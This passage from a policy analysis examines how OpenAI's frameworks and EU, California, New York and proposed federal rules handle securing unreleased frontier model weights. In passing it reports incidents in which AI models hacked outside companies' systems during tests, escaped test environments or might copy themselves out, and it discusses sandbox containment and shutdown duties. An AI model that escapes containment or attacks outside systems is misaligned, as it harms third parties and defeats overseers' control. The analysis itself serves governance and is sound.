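OpenAI had promised on 18 August to update its *Preparedness Framework* to cover these safeguards across training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstated this as rewriting the whole rulebook, since OpenAI said it would build on the existing framework.

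OpenAI does not seem to have published a revised *Preparedness Framework* by mid-November. Its confirmation of 1 September linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety documentation. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and none was a new version. The post of 18 November describes the company's practices but does not replace the policy.

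OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is separate from its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's public commitment on Critical models therefore still dates from before it had such a model, and it is doubtful that the company fully kept it. OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified controls for that level, but it paused only some of the work on Astra. It could reasonably reply that on 7 August it had not yet established that the model was Critical, and that by 1 September it had written requirements for its most sensitive work. But its announcements on Astra include no standard for preventing weight theft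 at the Critical level, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met that part of the promise.

### A late finding, judged by the developer

OpenAI recognised the danger earlier than a release-time trigger would have required, but probably after much of Astra's training. It did not publish the date training began or the share completed by 7 August. But by then Astra was capable enough to alarm its testers, and staff were using it in enough internal work for a pause to matter. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI was preparing to release it. This sequence resembles the rule in the Heron example that is triggered by a checkpoint test, and OpenAI's posts from August and 1 September mention no earlier forecast that Astra would become Critical.

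If Astra crossed the threshold some weeks before the tests, its weights had only the protection meant for a High model during those weeks and until the upgrade was finished. If OpenAI had extended its working assumption about the High level to the Critical level when it began training Astra, it could have prepared the stronger controls in advance, and fewer workloads would have had to stop in August.

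OpenAI also decided for itself what the finding required and whether it had complied. Under its policy, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called the norm of pausing "fragile" and noted that there was no referee.

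OpenAI announced an unwelcome finding before it was certain and accepted some delay, despite its commercial interest in a lower rating. That counts against the suspicion that a developer judging itself will always find a reason to continue. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's abilities, published in December, support the high rating, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of containment in the July incident. But OpenAI has not announced any comparable outside check on whether a thief could have copied Astra's weights in August, or could now.

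The timing of the test may matter less for the next models. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI can now assume that any successor will reach that level and protect its weights from the first checkpoint. A threshold based on tests is most likely to trigger stricter security late for the first model that crosses it, when the ability is still rare.

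## 2025 to December 2026: laws in force and bills before Congress

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already dealt with the security of unreleased weights when OpenAI had to decide how to protect Astra. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three sets a security level such as RAND's SL3. Each lets the company decide how well to protect its weights, then holds it to that decision, though some do so more strictly than others.

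| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty to secure weights? | Yes, to an "adequate" level; under the Code, the company names the attackers it must stop | A duty to publish security practices and follow them | Much the same as California's |
| When does it begin? | During development, according to the Code; lawyers dispute this for research | Arguably on the first day of a large enough run | Possibly only once a company has trained a covered model |
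| What starts it? | More than 10^25 training operations, then the model's abilities | More than 10^26 operations, used or planned, and annual revenue above $500 million | A compute threshold |
| Who checks? | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's attorney general | The Department of Financial Services and, for some duties, the attorney general |

### The European duty and its Code of Practice

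The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Act's rules for these companies have applied since 2 August 2025. The security duty covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047.

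"Adequate" is vague, and a voluntary Code of Practice narrows its meaning. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces. Signing the Code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

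Signatories promise to protect a model "along the entire model lifecycle", until they publish its weights or securely delete them. This covers old checkpoints that are no longer used but still stored. Each company writes a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include criminals and other non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also reflect the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

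The Code does not name states among these attackers, so a company decides for itself whether to expect one. Two companies with equally dangerous models could set goals as far apart as SL3 and SL5. The Code is more specific about measures. Among other things, signatories have to:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that holds weights;
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory;
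- set up alerts in case someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage;
- limit the number of people who can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, and review permissions at least every six months;
- check the backgrounds of staff who could get access.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The register is especially useful during training, when the number of checkpoints grows. But the Code omits the numerical limits that make RAND's levels demanding, such as the SL3 rule that at most 20 people can copy the weights.

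It also classifies some containment measures as security. A model that tries to copy itself to an outside machine counts as an insider threat, and signatories must run models in sandboxes to prevent this.

### Staging protection as a model improves

Signatories may introduce the measures in stages over the model's life, "in line with the increase in model capabilities". The company's own judgement of how capable the model has become, or soon will be, therefore determines when each stage starts.

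Under the Code, a company makes this judgement by defining measurable tiers of ability for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and outlining the safeguards that each tier would require. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. This estimate is a forecast of L, the lead time compared earlier with the length of a security upgrade. These provisions do not require the company to compare the estimate with the time its next upgrade will take. A company could meet the requirement to make an estimate even if it expected a dangerous model in 12 months and knew that the upgrade would take 24.

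A separate rule may apply to that company later. Signatories may continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. If they can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, they have to take measures before they proceed. In the Heron example, staff forecast the dangerous ability on 1 May 2027, 101 days before the model acquires it. The Code does not define "soon". If 101 days qualifies, the developer has to deal with the problem before it trains any further; otherwise, training can continue under the old protection for a while.

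Testing could also come late. During development, companies run quick, often automated tests at points they choose, such as after a certain time, amount of compute or stage of training. They must do a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market, and again if something important changes. A developer that spaces its quick tests widely may store a dangerous checkpoint for weeks before anyone notices.

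The paperwork starts before the full assessment. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and a signatory must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of that notice. If Heron's developer notifies the Commission when pretraining starts on 1 March 2027, its framework is due by 29 March. The framework lists the safeguards the company would need at each tier, so at least the plan must exist long before the model becomes dangerous.

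The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning resembles that of the January 2025 export rule. The exemption is awkward for models in training because an early checkpoint of almost any model would qualify, even though the finished model might be the most capable in the world. The European Commission states in its guidance that different stages of a model's development are not different models. This suggests that the company should judge the model as a whole, but it does not settle which stage's abilities count.

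### Does the Act reach models still in research?

The Commission must first settle a more basic dispute over whether the AI Act's exemption for research activities covers unreleased models. The dispute arose over containment, after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and similar incidents occurred at Anthropic. Foo reported on 31 July 2026, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that Commission officials were discussing the incidents with both companies. Anthropic had announced the day before that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

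Two days later, the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules. It can demand information, ask for access to a model, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market, but it says it prefers to begin with technical discussions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in late August that more than 30 companies had received requests. According to Nemko Digital, those requests concerned copyright, while selected developers of the most advanced models received separate requests about how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission evidently considers weight theft within its authority, however the question about research is resolved.

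The inquiry into the two companies became more formal in October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a report that both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. In a speech on 14 October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had requested information on security and other subjects. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Some lawyers said the research exemption excludes testing.

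*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

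The lawyers' objection is serious. If every test before release is exempt research, a developer has no duties under the EU AI Act for a model it has not yet put on the market, however dangerous the model is. The Code's references to development would not change this, because a voluntary code can explain the Act's duties but can hardly extend them.

On the other side, the duty to notify the Commission applies to companies that are still developing a model, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover development. The Code's drafters based their whole approach on managing risk before and after a model reaches the market, and they cited the Act's recitals in support. The Commission's view that a model remains the same model throughout its development also supports this reading. A company that intends to sell a model also has a weaker claim that its training is pure research than a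 university that will never sell one.

The two incidents are not ideal tests of the point for weight security, because an attack on an outside company has victims beyond the laboratory. The Commission might establish that such attacks fall under the Act without establishing that stored checkpoints do. If the lawyers win completely, the EU's security duty would begin only at release. Heron's weights would then be outside it until 1 February 2028, 175 days after the model became dangerous. If the exemption covers research but not ordinary work by employees, the gap would end after 52 days, when staff start using Heron on 1 October 2027.

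Enforcement will depend on staff as well as law, because checking whether a company has found and encrypted every copy of a checkpoint takes far more work than reading its framework. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by Pour Demain that the AI Office's planned staffing and budget look inadequate, and a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

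### SB 53 and unreleased weights

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required reasonable protection before training began. SB 53 instead requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. One of the subjects is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders.

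The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company therefore qualifies on the first day of its first large training run. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates, have to publish a framework. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $100 million in sales would not have to publish one, regardless of how dangerous its model was.

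The law is less clear about when it begins to cover the weights themselves. SB 53 defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose Heron's pretraining uses 2 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate and passes the threshold halfway through, on 1 May 2027. On a literal reading, the checkpoints from March and April contain no "model weights" in the legal sense, so the framework would not have to protect them from theft. On a broader reading, the legislators included developers who have only begun training so that the framework would cover the run from the start. The broader reading fits the law's purpose better, but the text does not state it explicitly.

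The threshold counts the original training run and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that stays below 10^26 in total still does not count as a frontier model, and Kaplan's figures on Claude show that some of the most capable models of 2026 stayed below it.

SB 53 is weakest on what happens after a theft. Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied Heron and did not reveal it, the developer might have nothing to report, at a time when a warning would be most useful. The 72-hour reporting duty in SB 1047 did not depend on anyone being hurt.

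Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. No official has to inspect a company's security. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Employees who work on such risks may report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. Employee reports are probably the law's most effective check during training, because an employee may know, for example, that checkpoints are stored unencrypted on an old server.

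The penalties are lower than the cost of waiting in the earlier example, where a run on 100,000 chips lost $432 million of computing time during a 90-day delay for better security. A company that ignored its own framework and carried on training would risk $1 million per violation in California and, if it had a turnover of $10 billion, up to $300 million in the EU.

### Publishing a practice and meeting a level

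SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks, but an analysis by the California State Assembly notes that it does not prescribe particular standards. Developers must comply with the framework they publish, but they choose the level it sets.

Under this rule, a company can break the law while protecting its weights better than a company that complies. If one company publishes a promise to keep its unreleased weights at SL2 and does so, while another promises SL4 but reaches only SL3, only the second has broken the law. Companies that want to avoid penalties will promise what they are sure they can deliver, or describe their practices too vaguely for anyone to prove a breach. They can also change their frameworks without anyone's approval, though after a material change they must publish the new version and a justification within 30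 days. Anthropic's decision to narrow ASL-3 in the same month it first applied the standard would have been lawful under this rule, provided the company explained the change.

Publication still lets customers, journalists and competitors compare companies' frameworks. A company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it risks breaking the law if it claims protection it does not have. But companies may redact details to protect their cybersecurity, and outsiders would often need those details to judge which attackers the security measures could stop.

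There is also a reasonable argument against writing a security level into law. RAND's experts could not agree on which measures would stop a state, and the SL5 draft anticipates substantial revision. A statute that fixed today's list could force companies to spend money on the wrong defences for years. The Code of Practice avoids this by making each company name the attackers it aims to stop and then requiring measures suited to that goal. This goes further than disclosure, because an official can ask whether the measures meet the goal, but it does not set a required security level, because the company chooses the goal.

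### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a stricter law. The RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, required large developers to have a safety and security protocol with reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A court could have judged whether a company's protections were reasonable, not only whether they matched what the company had promised.

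Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she approved amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the subjects the law now covers, including cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, in wording nearly identical to SB 53's.

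New York may differ slightly from California on when the duty begins. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, while California also includes those who have only started training one. If the New York statute is that narrow, it would not cover a company during its first large training run. The leading developers have all completed such runs, so this would mainly affect newcomers.

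The larger difference is that the amended law gives the New York Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, might use this authority to specify what a framework must say about weight security, or even when protection must start, but it doesn't have to. The attorney general can also enforce certain duties, and companies have 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

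### How OpenAI reads these laws

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* remains in effect as the company's own policy and is stricter in some respects.

The new document's processes for assessing and reducing risk apply mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They apply to models it uses internally only "in some cases", with respect to the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The cases mentioned do not include theft of a model in training.

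A separate section on security does cover unreleased weights. OpenAI encrypts them in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, requires more than one person to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. It also limits how fast anyone can extract data through interfaces to the weights, screens staff, and runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. These measures closely match the headings of the Code's security appendix. The document does not specify which attackers the measures should stop, name a security level, or describe how protection increases from one capability tier to the next. It is only the public summary for EU purposes, so the AI Office may have received a more precise Security Goal.

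OpenAI also interprets the Code's testing points narrowly. The Code suggests triggers such as elapsed time, training compute and stage of development. OpenAI's examples are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The second could apply during training, but only once staff already have reason to suspect such a change.

This division between two documents limits what California can enforce. The state can penalise a company for breaking its frontier AI framework, but OpenAI has designated only the new document as its framework. The older document contains the promises that matter most during training, which are to secure "High" models against theft as they are developed and to halt work on "Critical" models until a security standard exists. OpenAI may have fallen short of its own policy when it confirmed that Astra was Critical without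 publishing such a standard, but California would have difficulty penalising it for that. The attorney general could argue that the two documents belong together, since OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices, or that a broken promise amounts to a misleading statement. Both arguments are harder to win than a claim that OpenAI breached the framework itself.

OpenAI's approach seems a fair reading of the laws as written. Neither California nor the EU requires a company to make every voluntary promise enforceable, and a company that did so would take on a legal risk its competitors avoid. As a result, the strictest training-time triggers remain in the documents with the least legal force.

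### The federal proposals

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could replace the state duties with stronger or weaker ones. The July 2026 incidents prompted members of Congress to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act that month. The bill would require AI companies to keep a means of switching off, slowing or pausing their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wanted Congress to pass the bill within the year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation.

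This is a containment duty, similar to the shutdown duty in SB 1047, and it depends on weight security. A company can switch off the copies on its own machines, but not a stolen copy running elsewhere, or a copy on an outside server if the model copied itself there. A shutdown requirement without a security requirement therefore works only as long as nobody steals the weights.

Other federal proposals that autumn included a draft bill by Anthropic, which Politico published in October, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

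A rule can slow or stop development without securing the weights. If a regulator had stopped Heron's training before 10 August 2027, the dangerous weights would never have existed, and no security measure could do better than that. Stopping it on 1 September, after the test, would have left the dangerous checkpoints in storage. Under a release-time trigger, a 30-day government review before release would lengthen Heron's dangerous exposure from 175 days to 205, unless the law also required better security during the review.

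Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues for a firmer federal duty. The advocacy group preferred the original RAISE Act because requiring reasonable cybersecurity gives people some recourse against a company that fails to protect them. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures based on industry best practices. An agency could then raise the required level of weight security as models improved, whereas SB 53 only has a state department recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

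An agency standard would avoid the main objection to fixing a security level in statute, because officials can revise a standard faster than legislators can amend a law. The objection about cost would remain, but a national minimum would apply to every American developer at once, which partly answers the companies' complaint that they cannot adopt such levels alone. It would not address competitors abroad. If Congress adopted a disclosure rule like California's and overrode state law completely, New York would lose the power to set a stricter rule.
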